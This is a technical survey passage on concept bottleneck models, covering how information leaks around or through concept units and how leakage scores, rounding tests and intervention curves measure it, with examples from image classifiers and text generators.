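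Adding a few hundred topics would not solve this, because topic and tone usually stay the same for a whole sentence, while the right next word changes at every position. Three hundred yes-or-no labels could hold 300 bits, which is more than the 17 or so needed to pick one token out of 100,000. But if units with such labels did determine the next word, they would have to carry grammar, spelling and facts under names like "sports".

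A test by Ranjbar and colleagues gives some idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it must predict through concepts alone. They blanked out one verb in a sentence and had the Qwen model predict it from the whole vocabulary, using only 768 concept units that were free to take on any meaning. The right word was the model's first guess 50.8% of the time and among its first ten 80.9% of the time, compared with 52.7% and 86.8% for a matched model without concepts. The concept model did slightly better on auxiliaries such as "have" but worse on ordinary verbs, where it scored 38.8% and the matched model 43.4%. A fixed list of labels would give a model less freedom than these units had, and writing whole texts is harder than filling one blank.

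Designers of generators therefore add unlabelled units. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) divides a generator into the part before the concept layer, the layer itself and the part after it. The paper tests this design on three families of generative model, none of them language models. Besides the usual concept loss, it introduces an orthogonality loss, which pushes the labelled and unlabelled units to encode different information.

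Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, carried the design over to sequences of amino acids. Their vocabulary has only 33 tokens and their concept list has 718 entries, and they still kept an unlabelled part. The arithmetic of their output layer makes the reason plain. The model fills in masked positions in a protein, and the scores for the tokens at position i are

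V·z + U·uᵢ,

where z is the labelled part and uᵢ the unlabelled part. The model computes z once for the whole protein, so it's the same at every position. Subtracting the scores at position j from those at position i gives U·(uᵢ − uⱼ), and the labelled part cancels out. The concepts can make an amino acid more likely throughout the protein, but only the unlabelled part can determine where it goes.

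Their orthogonality loss reduces the cosine similarity between the two parts, which is zero when the vectors are at right angles. They note that this "encourages, but does not guarantee, disentanglement". For example, if the labelled part is (c, 0) and the unlabelled part is (0, c), the two are at right angles, but each reveals c completely.

### A text generator with labelled and unlabelled units

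Sun and colleagues build their text generator on Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters. They feed its final hidden state into two parallel layers, one with labelled concept units and one with unlabelled units. The model sets negative concept values to zero, then concatenates the outputs of both layers and passes them to a linear layer, which produces the logits.

Sun and colleagues recognise that the output might come to depend mostly on the unlabelled units and make the concept units irrelevant. To prevent it, they train an opponent, a linear classifier that tries to recognise the concept from the unlabelled units alone. The unlabelled layer learns to make the opponent give every concept the same probability, as it would if it had no information. The total loss has five terms:

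- the concept loss, for matching the concept labels;
- the token loss, for predicting the next word;
- the detection loss, which trains the opponent;
- the negative entropy of the opponent's guesses, which trains the unlabelled layer to confuse it;
- a penalty on the weights that lead from the concept units to the vocabulary, which keeps most of them at or near zero.

The last term makes the labelled route easier to read, but it also penalizes the model for using that route and adds no penalty for using the unlabelled one.

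The concepts in these experiments are just the classes of each data set, which range in number from two for reviews (positive and negative) to 14 for encyclopedia entries. To test steering, Sun and colleagues set the unit for one class to 100 and the others to 0, generated texts without a prompt, and had a separate classifier judge whether each text belonged to the chosen class. The last column gives the success rate of picking a class at random.

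| Data set | Number of concepts | Steering with the opponent | Steering without it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% | 57% | 50% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 50% |
| AG News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 25% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 76% | 21% | 7% |

Sun and colleagues describe steering without the opponent as close to random. That is a fair description of the film review results, but on the news stories this steering succeeded twice as often as it would by chance.

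The concept units recognised the right class in 94% to 99% of texts, and training without the opponent changed this by less than half a percentage point. An auditor who checked only the units' accuracy could not have told the two models apart. But when someone changed the concept units, the text mostly followed the change in the model trained with the opponent, and often didn't in the model trained without it. The best explanation is that the second model's unlabelled units also encoded the class.

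The opponent addresses only part of the bypass. It checks only for the data set's classes, so the unlabelled units can still carry any other information. It is also linear, so it could miss a copy of the class in a nonlinear form. Stronger methods of cleaning a residual also require specifying what to remove.

### What attention and earlier words carry past the layer

Even if a generator like this had no unlabelled units, its diagram would differ from a classifier's, because a generator makes a series of predictions and the diagram has to include all of them.

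The concept layer sits after the whole backbone, the stack of layers that computes the hidden states. The model computes the concept values at position t, written zₜ, from the top hidden state and uses them only to choose the next word. No layer of the backbone receives zₜ. At later positions, attention collects information from earlier hidden states in the lower layers, and these states never passed through the concept layer. The prompt's influence on the fiftieth word of a text can therefore bypass the concept units at positions 1 to 49 and pass through only the units that produce the fiftieth word.

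For example, a prompt might mention that the restaurant's owner is paying for the review and ask for a description of the evening. While the model writes about the decorations, the active units might be those for "restaurant" and "polite tone". Attention can still carry the information about payment forward to a later sentence, where it leads the model to praise the wine. The unit for praise then activates correctly, but there may never have been a unit that showed the payment. If the payment instead leads the model to leave out a complaint about slow service, there may be no sentence at which a unit could have shown that effect.

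Words already written provide a second route. Once the model has chosen a word, it joins the context and every later position can use it. If the unit for praise is on, the model might write "pleasant" or "superb". Both fit the label, but they can lead to different continuations. In the generator with four topics, the concept values at one position hold at most 2 bits, while a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to 17. Part of the choice is random, and that part carries no information about the prompt. An auditor can read the words, unlike hidden states, but the concept values don't record how the model later uses those words.

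If we change zₜ but make the model continue with the same next word as before, every later prediction will be exactly the same, because the only arrow out of zₜ leads to that word. This is easy to check. An edit to zₜ can therefore affect the rest of the text only by changing the next word. To affect later positions through attention, an edit has to come earlier in the computation. Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B this way, adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in the layers below its concept layer.

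Without unlabelled units, every path from the prompt to the finished text would still pass through the concept values at some position. Someone who read all of these values exactly would have everything that reached the output head, but they would see only the last step behind each word, not the computation that led to it.

A designer can also put the concepts before the generator instead of after it. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) extends the work of Sun and colleagues this way. Its encoder condenses a review into 32 numbers for each of four attributes, such as sentiment and cuisine, and the system feeds this code into every layer of the generator. In training, the generator receives the code and the preceding words of the review. When someone uses the system, there is no source review, only a code made to match the chosen labels, so attention cannot carry information from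 a source text around the code.

The code carries far more information than the labels. Bing and Shao found that codes varied more between reviews with the same labels than between different combinations of labels. They also compared two ways of making a code. The first adjusted the code's numbers until the model's own classifiers predicted the desired labels. Across four models, the resulting texts had the right attributes 41% to 47% of the time, when chance was about 42.5%. The second estimated the average code of reviews with the desired labels. The resulting texts had the right attributes 55% to 76% of the time on a combination of labels held out of training.

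The adjusted codes were three to seven times as far from the training codes as working codes were. Penalising this distance raised accuracy to between 53% and 57% on the two models Bing and Shao tried. A code can therefore have exactly the right labels but almost no control over the attributes they name, because the generator also responds to features of the code that the labels don't capture.

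## Measuring the information a concept unit should not have

Tracing a model's connections can reveal a path around the concept units, but not extra information inside them. Measuring that extra information requires a baseline for what a unit should carry, usually the concept's true label. The main measures differ in the data they need and the leaks they fail to detect.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can overlook |
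|---|---|---|
| Concepts-task leakage score | Unit values, true labels, right answers | Leaks that appear only when several units are combined |
| Interconcept leakage score | Unit values, true labels | Surplus information that only one unit carries |
| Conditional leakage | Unit values, true labels, right answers, two trained classifiers, many examples | Which unit leaks |
| Predicting one concept from another's unit | Unit values, true labels, a small network for each pair | Leaks about anything outside the concept list |
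| Soft against hard accuracy | Right answers, but no concept labels | Leaks through hard values |
| Retraining on shuffled labels | The training data and the means to retrain | Whether the original model relied on the leak |
| Own against true concept values | True labels and access to the concept layer | Leaks that help less than corrected mistakes do |

### Comparing a unit with its label

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores built from mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) takes the information a unit carries about the right answer, subtracts what the true label carries, and divides by the answer's entropy:

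CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

Here ĉᵢ is the value of unit i, cᵢ is its true label and y is the right answer. The score runs from 0 to 1. If the unit carries less information about the answer than its label does, the formula gives 0, because Parisini and colleagues regard this as poor concept learning, not leakage. A model's overall CTL is the average over its units.

In the coin example, the unit carries one full bit of information about Y and the label carries none, so the CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. For the rounded value, the CTL is 0.

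The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares two units with each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The subtraction removes the dependence that concepts often have in reality, as good food and good service might, so that only the dependence beyond that counts as leakage. Suppose the small differences in the coin unit tracked a second, independent concept D instead of Y, and D's own unit output D. The coin unit would have an entropy of 2 bits, D's unit would have 1 bit, and they would share 1 bit, giving an ICL of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A high ICL doesn't prove that one unit carries the other's concept, because two units that both track the reviewer's city would also score above zero.

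A CTL score depends on the task. With 200 equally common bird species, H(y) is 7.6 bits, so a unit that leaks one bit about the species has a CTL of only 0.13. If it is the only leaky unit among 112, the model's average CTL is about 0.001. The scores of individual units are therefore worth reading too. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can differ considerably between concepts in the same model.

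An auditor needs concept accuracy as well as CTL, because a unit can have the wrong content and still have a CTL of 0. In the earlier diner example, good food and fair price each carry 0.31 bits about the verdict, so a "good food" unit that encoded fair price instead would have a CTL of 0 but a concept accuracy of only 50%.

### How well the scores predict behaviour under intervention

Parisini and colleagues checked their scores against a practical consequence of leakage. They gave each model's predictor the true concept labels and compared its accuracy with that of a new predictor trained on those labels. The gap shows how much the original predictor depended on something other than the labelled values.

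They also tested an older measure, the oracle impurity score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others proposed in 2023. For each pair of concepts, it compares how well a small trained network predicts one concept's true label from the other concept's unit with how well that label can be predicted from the other concept's true label. The table gives the correlation of each score with the accuracy gap, across at least 60 jointly trained models for each data set.

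| Data | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synthetic data sets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL did better than the oracle impurity score on all eight data sets, and its correlation was statistically significant each time. The ICL did better on only five, so the paper's claim that both scores systematically outperform the older one is too strong. Even the CTL leaves much of the variation between models unexplained, since a correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of it.

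The correlations may also make the scores look better than they are, because λ varied by a factor of at least 1,000 within each data set, and a model with a very small λ tends to have both high leakage and a large gap. Comparing matched models is more convincing. Two models of coloured 3D shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, but one had no gap and the other had a gap of 67 points. The CTL and ICL together clearly separated the two models.

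Independently trained models with hard concepts provide another check, since their predictors cannot have learned to use surplus information. The CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, but the oracle impurity score was not. One likely reason is that its formula squares the differences between unit and label, so a unit that is slightly worse than its label at predicting another concept raises the score just as a leaky unit does.

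The scores support the earlier account of what causes leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and its lowest level was higher for logits than for probabilities. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues add another cause, a predictor too simple for the task. When they changed the task so that a linear predictor could no longer compute the answer from the true labels, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. However, a linear predictor can still compute one of their three modified tasks exactly, because its rule, as printed, amounts to "concept 3 and at least one of concepts 1 and 2". Without that task, leakage rose in at least 4 of the remaining 6 comparisons.

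### When each concept has a vector instead of a number

Concept embedding models give the predictor a vector for each concept. For every input, the model computes a "present" vector, an "absent" vector and a probability p that the concept is present. The predictor receives the mixture

p × present + (1 − p) × absent.

Training compares p with the concept label but doesn't check what else the vectors contain, so they can carry a lot of information about the input. A person inspecting the model sees p, while the predictor uses the vectors.

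Parisini and colleagues could not apply the CTL to these vectors. Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single number from an estimate for a 16-number vector would give a result that included the difference in bias as well as the leak. They instead measured how much information the vectors carried about the answer, without subtracting a baseline, and compared models. Task accuracy was higher in models whose vectors carried more of this information, but it showed no such relationship with concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that these models kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird photographs after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

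As concept training became stricter, the CTL and ICL of the probabilities fell, much as they do in an ordinary bottleneck, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. An auditor who scored only the displayed probabilities would wrongly conclude that leakage was decreasing.

Parisini and colleagues also found that training with interventions can cause leakage. During this training, a concept embedding model receives the true labels for a random share of its concepts, and each label selects the matching one of that concept's two vectors. The model can improve its answers by putting more information about the task into the matching vector than into the other. This happened on two of five data sets. Such a model responds well to corrections partly because each correction also adds information about the answer beyond the concept's label.

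### Leaks spread over several units

The CTL is computed on one unit at a time and the ICL on two, but both can miss information about the verdict that units carry only in combination. Suppose a review classifier's "good food" score is slightly higher when the review has an even number of words. Its "good service" score is slightly higher when the review either has an even word count or is positive, but not both. If half the reviews have an even count, half are positive, and the two properties are independent, neither shift alone gives any information about the verdict, but together they determine it. Both units have a CTL of 0, and the ICL is also 0 if the two concepts are unrelated to each other and to the verdict. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact case, but the cat-and-dog classifier that compares "fur" with "tail" is a milder one.

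Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring all the units at once. Their measure is the information that the unit values add about the answer for someone who already has every true label:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

It equals 1 bit in the word-count example and also in the original coin example. It doesn't show which unit is responsible.

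To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true labels and another to predict it from both the labels and the unit values. Each classifier's average loss on new examples estimates one entropy, where the loss is −log of the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Before computing the loss, they rescale each classifier's outputs so that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, because an overconfident classifier can have a high loss even when its guesses are good.

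No classifier is perfect, so each average loss exceeds the entropy it stands for, apart from sampling error. The result is

estimate = true leakage + excess loss of the labels-only classifier − excess loss of the other classifier.

The leakage estimate is too high if the labels-only classifier is too simple to learn how the concepts determine the answer. It is too low, and may be negative, if the classifier with both inputs is weak. This weakness can easily occur when there are many units and few examples, because the extra inputs make overfitting easier.

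Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled the leak. Some input features influenced the true concepts, while the rest affected only the simulated unit values and the answer. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage, and the estimates fell in almost every setting. The settings ranged from 500 to 10,000 examples and used 50 or 200 concepts. A few estimates were negative, all in the smallest settings. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest results, and simple neural networks became less reliable as noise and complexity increased.

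The simulations show that the estimate rises and falls with leakage, which is enough to compare similar models. Individual values are less reliable, because different classifiers gave different values for the same data.

### Cheaper tests

Someone without concept labels can round the unit values and measure how far accuracy falls, as Lockhart and colleagues did. A large drop suggests leakage, although part of it may reflect real uncertainty that rounding discards. Comparing separately trained soft and hard models is less informative. In Park's experiments, the soft model scored 0.3 points higher on birds, and 0.8 and 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The hard models were also trained jointly, so they may have recovered some of the lost information through their errors.

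The oracle impurity score is based on predicting one concept from another concept's unit. This prediction is useful on its own when the list of concepts is short, but it needs a baseline, which is the same prediction made from the other concept's true label. Without that baseline, an auditor could mistake an ordinary link between good food and good service for a leak.

In a more drastic test, Park moved the concept labels to randomly chosen images and retrained the model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and combinations but are unrelated to their new images. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

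| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Park's latent class model, with hard concepts | 1.0% |
| Stochastic concept bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 65.3% |

The label-free model was almost as accurate as it had been with real concepts. In this model, a language model writes the list of concepts, and the image-and-text model CLIP scores how well each one matches an image. The concept layer learns to reproduce those scores, and a linear predictor receives its standardised continuous outputs. With shuffled scores the layer has little to learn, so its outputs should hardly vary, but standardising them would magnify whatever variation remained. With 892 units, the remaining variation could be enough to identify the class.

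Park had to switch off the system's quality filter for this test because it would have rejected every concept. The result shows that this design can reach high accuracy with 892 meaningless units, so high accuracy is not evidence that the concepts matter. The model trained on real concepts may still have used their meaning to some extent.

Park's other test compares a model's accuracy using its own concept values with its accuracy using the true ones. If the predictor relies on what the concepts mean, true values should help. On CIFAR-10, supplying 50 of the 143 true values raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%, but lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%. The "true" values came from CLIP, not from people, but they helped the hard model, so labeling errors are unlikely to fully explain the label-free model's drop. A rise in accuracy is harder to interpret, because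 correcting the encoder's mistakes can outweigh the loss of leaked information.

### What a unit contains and what the model uses

The information-based scores all describe what the units contain, but the model may not use all of that information, and it may use information from elsewhere. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both possibilities with a benchmark in which the task is to sort pictures of invented robots into two types by their body parts. The benchmark generates the robots from a known rule, so the true concepts are certain. For the leakage test, the concept list deliberately omitted four of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of those four.

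The researchers computed the CTL and ICL for four kinds of model. In a separate test, they replaced selected concepts with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changes none of the answers, so any loss of accuracy comes from removing other information. The last column gives the average change in accuracy on the robots selected for the test.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own rounded answers |
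|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM learns the concepts and the answer jointly. ECBM has almost no measured leakage because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the answer directly from the image rather than through its concept units. An auditor who ranked the four models by CTL would therefore choose the one whose displayed concepts had the least to do with its predictions. When someone replaces its concepts, ECBM predicts from them instead and loses 6 points, which shows that the image route had been contributing.

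The plain model shows the opposite discrepancy. Its CTL is well above zero, but rounding made no difference because its predictor already uses yes-or-no values. The extra information measured must be in finer differences that the predictor never receives or in mistakes in the rounded values, and only those mistakes could affect the output.

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the small difference between ProbCBM and the concept embedding model may be due to chance. Skirzyński and colleagues describe the CTL as a property of the "predicted concept". If they computed it from the displayed probabilities, it leaves out whatever the embedding vectors contain, and the score of 0.098 understates the concept embedding model's leakage.

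Their rounding test also helps interpret Park's comparison of a model's own concept values with the true ones. For a label-free model with automatically labelled concepts, supplying the true values lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, and supplying the model's own rounded answers lowered it by 11.3. So most of the drop occurred without any change to the concept answers. The test is a sensible first check for a model with soft concepts because it needs no concept labels.

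### Continuous values and noisy labels

With soft concepts, almost every value occurs only once, so we cannot estimate mutual information by counting. Parisini and colleagues instead estimate it from the distance between each data point and its three nearest neighbours. This works well in one or two dimensions. With more dimensions, the points become sparser and the distances between them more alike, so the method needs far more data.

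The ICL is also hard to interpret because it divides by the entropy of the unit values. Continuous values have no finite entropy in bits, since each extra decimal place can add more. The score therefore depends on how finely the estimator distinguishes values and on the number of examples. Scores are comparable between models when the method and sample size are the same, but a score of 0.1 on its own has no fixed meaning.

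Mutual information also doesn't depend on how far apart the values are. In the coin example, the finer code of 0.9 and 0.899 would have the same CTL as the original, although it is harder to exploit. A high score can therefore overstate the practical effect.

Labelling errors can make a concept unit appear to leak information when it does not. Suppose a concept fully determines a yes-or-no answer, both answers are equally likely, and the unit is always right, but the annotators mislabelled a random tenth of the examples. Their labels carry 0.53 bits about the answer and the unit carries 1 bit, so the CTL is 0.47 bits. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues also gives 0.47 bits, and both values are due entirely to the annotators' mistakes.

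Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten data sets used most in papers on concept bottlenecks and found labelling problems in all of them. CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, has noisy and missing labels. An auditor can have two people label a sample independently and estimate how large a leakage score their disagreements alone would produce. Only a score above that level needs another explanation.

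### When the output is text

The measures above were designed for answers chosen from a short list. For a text generator, the obvious substitute for the answer is the next token, but this makes the CTL hard to interpret. Suppose the next token has an entropy of 10 bits and a unit carries 0.1 bits of surplus information about it. The CTL is 0.01, which looks negligible, but over a 500-token review the surplus could total as much as 50 bits, more than enough to convey who paid for the review.

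The conditional measure carries over more easily because it only requires two predictors of the next token, one given the concept labels and one given both the labels and the unit values. The auditor must also decide whether to give the predictors the preceding text. If they receive the whole prompt and everything written so far, the measure is always zero, because the model computed the unit values from that same text. If they receive none of it, the measure counts information about grammar and word order that is already visible in the text. A reasonable compromise is to supply the words already written but withhold the prompt. The measure then captures what the units reveal about the next token beyond the labels and the visible text, including the influence of hidden instructions.

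Labels are another obstacle, because a label such as "polite tone" usually applies to a whole passage, while the unit has a new value at every token. If the unit's value rises at polite phrases and falls between them, comparing it with a constant label counts this variation as surplus information, even though it may be what the concept's name implies. Measuring leakage token by token therefore requires labels for individual tokens.

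An auditor can instead choose a property of the finished text as the answer, such as whether a review recommends the wine. The answer is then a class again, so all the formulas apply. But the unit values now come from every position. Fifty concepts over 200 tokens make 10,000 numbers for each text, so the auditor must either average them, which could erase a leak, or face severe problems of high dimension. The score also covers only the chosen property. An auditor who suspected paid praise for the wine could test for it, but a low score would not show whether the model had left out a complaint.

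## Editing concepts to test whether the labels are true

Leakage scores describe what a concept unit contains. An intervention test shows how the output changes when someone replaces the unit's value with the true one. If a unit means what its label says and the predictor uses it that way, correcting its errors should make the output more accurate.

### Running the test

The test needs examples with known concept labels and known right answers.

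1. Measure the model's accuracy without any edits.
2. Replace one predicted concept with its true value in every example, let the predictor compute new outputs, and measure accuracy again.
3. Keep that edit, replace another concept, and continue until every concept has its true value.
4. Plot accuracy against the number of concepts replaced.

Researchers call the plot an intervention curve. For their x-ray curves, Koh and colleagues worked out one order of edits on separate data and used it for every image. For the birds, they chose the order at random and replaced related concepts together, so that a single edit supplied the wing's colour rather than only whether it was red. They didn't edit a concept if the photograph didn't show the relevant part of the bird. They still describe the bird results as optimistic, partly because the test assumes that whoever corrects the concepts never makes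 a mistake.

The order of the edits affects the shape of the curve but not its two ends, since the predictor always uses the encoder's own scores at the left end and the true labels at the right. The independent x-ray model, whose predictor had learned from true labels, was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models at the left end and more accurate at the right end. A model can therefore do worse at the right end simply because the edited values are unfamiliar to its predictor. Koh and colleagues also rebuilt the joint bird model to pass on probabilities instead of logits. This made edits work better but raised the error before any edit from 19.9% to 22.4%.

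### Rising, flat and falling curves

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily as concepts are corrected in models whose training penalises excess information in the concept units. Models with hard concepts leak little, but they started far lower and improved more slowly over the first few corrections, so a steeper curve does not show that a model leaks less.

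A rising curve shows only that the edits help on balance. Suppose correcting every concept turns 10 wrong answers in 100 into right ones, but also erases surplus information that the predictor needed to get 6 others right. Accuracy rises by 4 points, even though the model depended on leakage for those 6 answers. Counting improved and worsened answers separately would reveal this dependence.

A flat curve may mean that the predictor doesn't use the concepts, that the concepts don't matter for the task, or that the encoder already scored them correctly, so there was nothing to correct. Setting the concepts to deliberately wrong values helps to tell these apart. If the encoder was right and the predictor uses the concepts, true values will change little, but wrong values will make the predictions worse.

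*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) runs both tests on the bird photographs. The paper's model, LDCBM, gained almost as much from true values as an ordinary concept bottleneck did, and more than a concept embedding model. It also lost more than the concept embedding model when every value was wrong. The paper rightly treats this as evidence that the model responds to its concepts, not as a direct measurement of leakage, because a predictor can respond strongly to a unit that carries surplus information.

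In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave a bird model 500 unlabelled units alongside its concepts. The model's accuracy barely changed as they corrected the concepts, whereas it rose when the model had only 20 such units. The concept scores were about equally accurate in both versions.

The four-value unit from the earlier coin example shows how a correct edit can lower accuracy. The unit's exact value gives both the concept C and the answer Y, which are independent of each other. An edit replaces that value with 1 or 0. Assume the predictor treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1.

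| C | Y | Value before the edit | Output before | Value after the edit | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. A predictor that responded differently to 1 and 0 would do no better, because the edited value contains no information about Y. The unit was already on the correct side of 0.5 every time, so the edit corrected no mistakes, and the whole drop comes from losing the extra information about Y in the unit's original value.

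*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the same explanation for drops in accuracy under intervention. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such a drop in CT-CBM, the text classifier that deletes its residual once its concept set seems complete. Its accuracy fell as the researchers replaced its concept values. They conclude that the concept layer encodes information about the task beyond what the concepts mean, and that the edits disrupt this information. This supports the earlier worry that CT-CBM's completeness test counts the extra information as part of the concepts.

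A curve can fall because of surplus information, but also because the concept labels are wrong, the edited values are unfamiliar, or the units never learned their concepts well. Koh and colleagues trained one joint x-ray model with very little weight on the concept labels, and its error rose slightly when they supplied the true concept values. They attribute this to concept scores that matched the true concepts poorly. The rounding test of Skirzyński and colleagues helps narrow down the cause.

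### Edits on unfamiliar inputs

An intervention curve applies only to the kind of input used to draw it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared curves for ordinary images with curves for images containing "salt and pepper" noise, which is a scatter of very bright and very dark specks. Once every displayed concept had been corrected, an ordinary concept bottleneck was equally accurate on both kinds of image, but a concept embedding model was much less accurate on the noisy ones.

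The difference arises because an edit in the ordinary bottleneck replaces a concept's score with a constant, 1 or 0, whereas an edit in a concept embedding model only chooses between the concept's "present" and "absent" vectors, both of which the network computes from the image. Once every concept in the ordinary bottleneck has been edited, its predictor receives the same numbers for a clean photograph and a noisy one.

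Suppose the "present" vector is (1, 0.3) for a clean photograph and (1, 5) for a noisy copy. Setting the concept to "present" for the noisy copy selects (1, 5), so the predictor still receives the 5, a value it may never have received in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. When they plotted the vectors that reach the predictor, clean and noisy images formed separate groups before and after the edits.

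Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard. After someone sets some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those concept values. A model that falls below this level would be more accurate if it ignored all other information about the input.

Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept two vectors that are the same for every input, and adds a part that depends on the input. It multiplies the added part by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.92, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. Noise tends to make the concept predictions less certain, so the input-dependent part, which noise can corrupt, has less influence.

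On a version of the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM identified 74.5% of ordinary photographs, about the same as a concept embedding model (74.4%) and well above an ordinary bottleneck (56.5%). On noisy images it usually met the minimum standard, while the other models designed for incomplete concept sets did not. It fell below that standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity faces, both of which have unreliable concept labels. The method depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. If the model were confidently wrong, the input-dependent part would stay almost at full strength. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that nobody can correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

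These experiments used images. For a text model, an auditor could plot a second curve using reviews that come from a different website or contain many typing errors. Corrections that work on familiar reviews may not work on these.

### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make a model ignore corrections, but denies that it has to. He cites several designs that deliberately let extra information through and still respond to edits about as well as models with minimal leakage, or better. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. R denotes the free part of the model's representation, such as its unlabelled units, and C̄ᵢ denotes the part that an edit to concept i changes.

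- Sufficiency requires I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The free part must carry all the information about the right answer that the concept labels leave out.
- Localization requires I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where Rᵢ is the free part belonging to concept i, Ĉ is the model's representation of the concepts and −i means "all except i". What a concept contributes to the answer must sit in the part that an edit changes.

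In the earlier diner example, where good food is the only listed concept, the free part must supply the missing half bit about price to achieve sufficiency. Localization is meant to keep information about the food in the food unit, so that editing that unit leaves no copy elsewhere.

However, a model that looks ideal, with the food in its own unit and the price in the free part, does not satisfy the localization formula taken literally. The left side is 0.5 bits and the right side is 0.31 bits, because food is more informative about the verdict once the price is known. The formula works better when the listed and missing concepts contribute separately to the answer.

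To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. This term, L_int, is the task loss when every concept has its true value and the free part stays as the model computed it. With the best possible predictor, it equals

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix H(Y|C), so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y;R|C), which is what sufficiency asks for. The proof assumes that localization already holds.

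There is an argument for localization itself, but no proof. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and the simplest way to do well after an edit is to use the edited units for the concepts and the free part for everything else. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept units. These neurons came to track their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.8%.

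The main experiment uses the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. It compares an independently trained bottleneck, which has minimal leakage, with a model that has 500 free units and is trained with L_int.

| | 22 concepts and 500 free units | 22 concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top five weights shared with a leak-free model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

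The last row compares each predictor's five largest weights for a species. Two leak-free models from different random starts shared 4.45 of them on average, and the model with free units shared 4.31 with a leak-free one. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the model with free units uses concepts much as a leak-free model does, and asks why people should call only one of them interpretable. The model also responded well to corrections, but without L_int its curve did not rise.

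Marcou and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, found a similar effect in their own design. With 500 free units and L_int, accuracy rose strongly as they corrected the concepts. After an edit, their model also updates its free units, using learned correlations between these units and the concepts.

These results show that a model can have a large bypass and still respond to corrections. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers. Five concept units with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 free units with a weight of 0.1 would add 50 if each had a value of 1. The free units could therefore outweigh the concept units without appearing among the top five. Measuring the residual's share of each decision, as an early version of the CT-CBM paper did, would be more informative.

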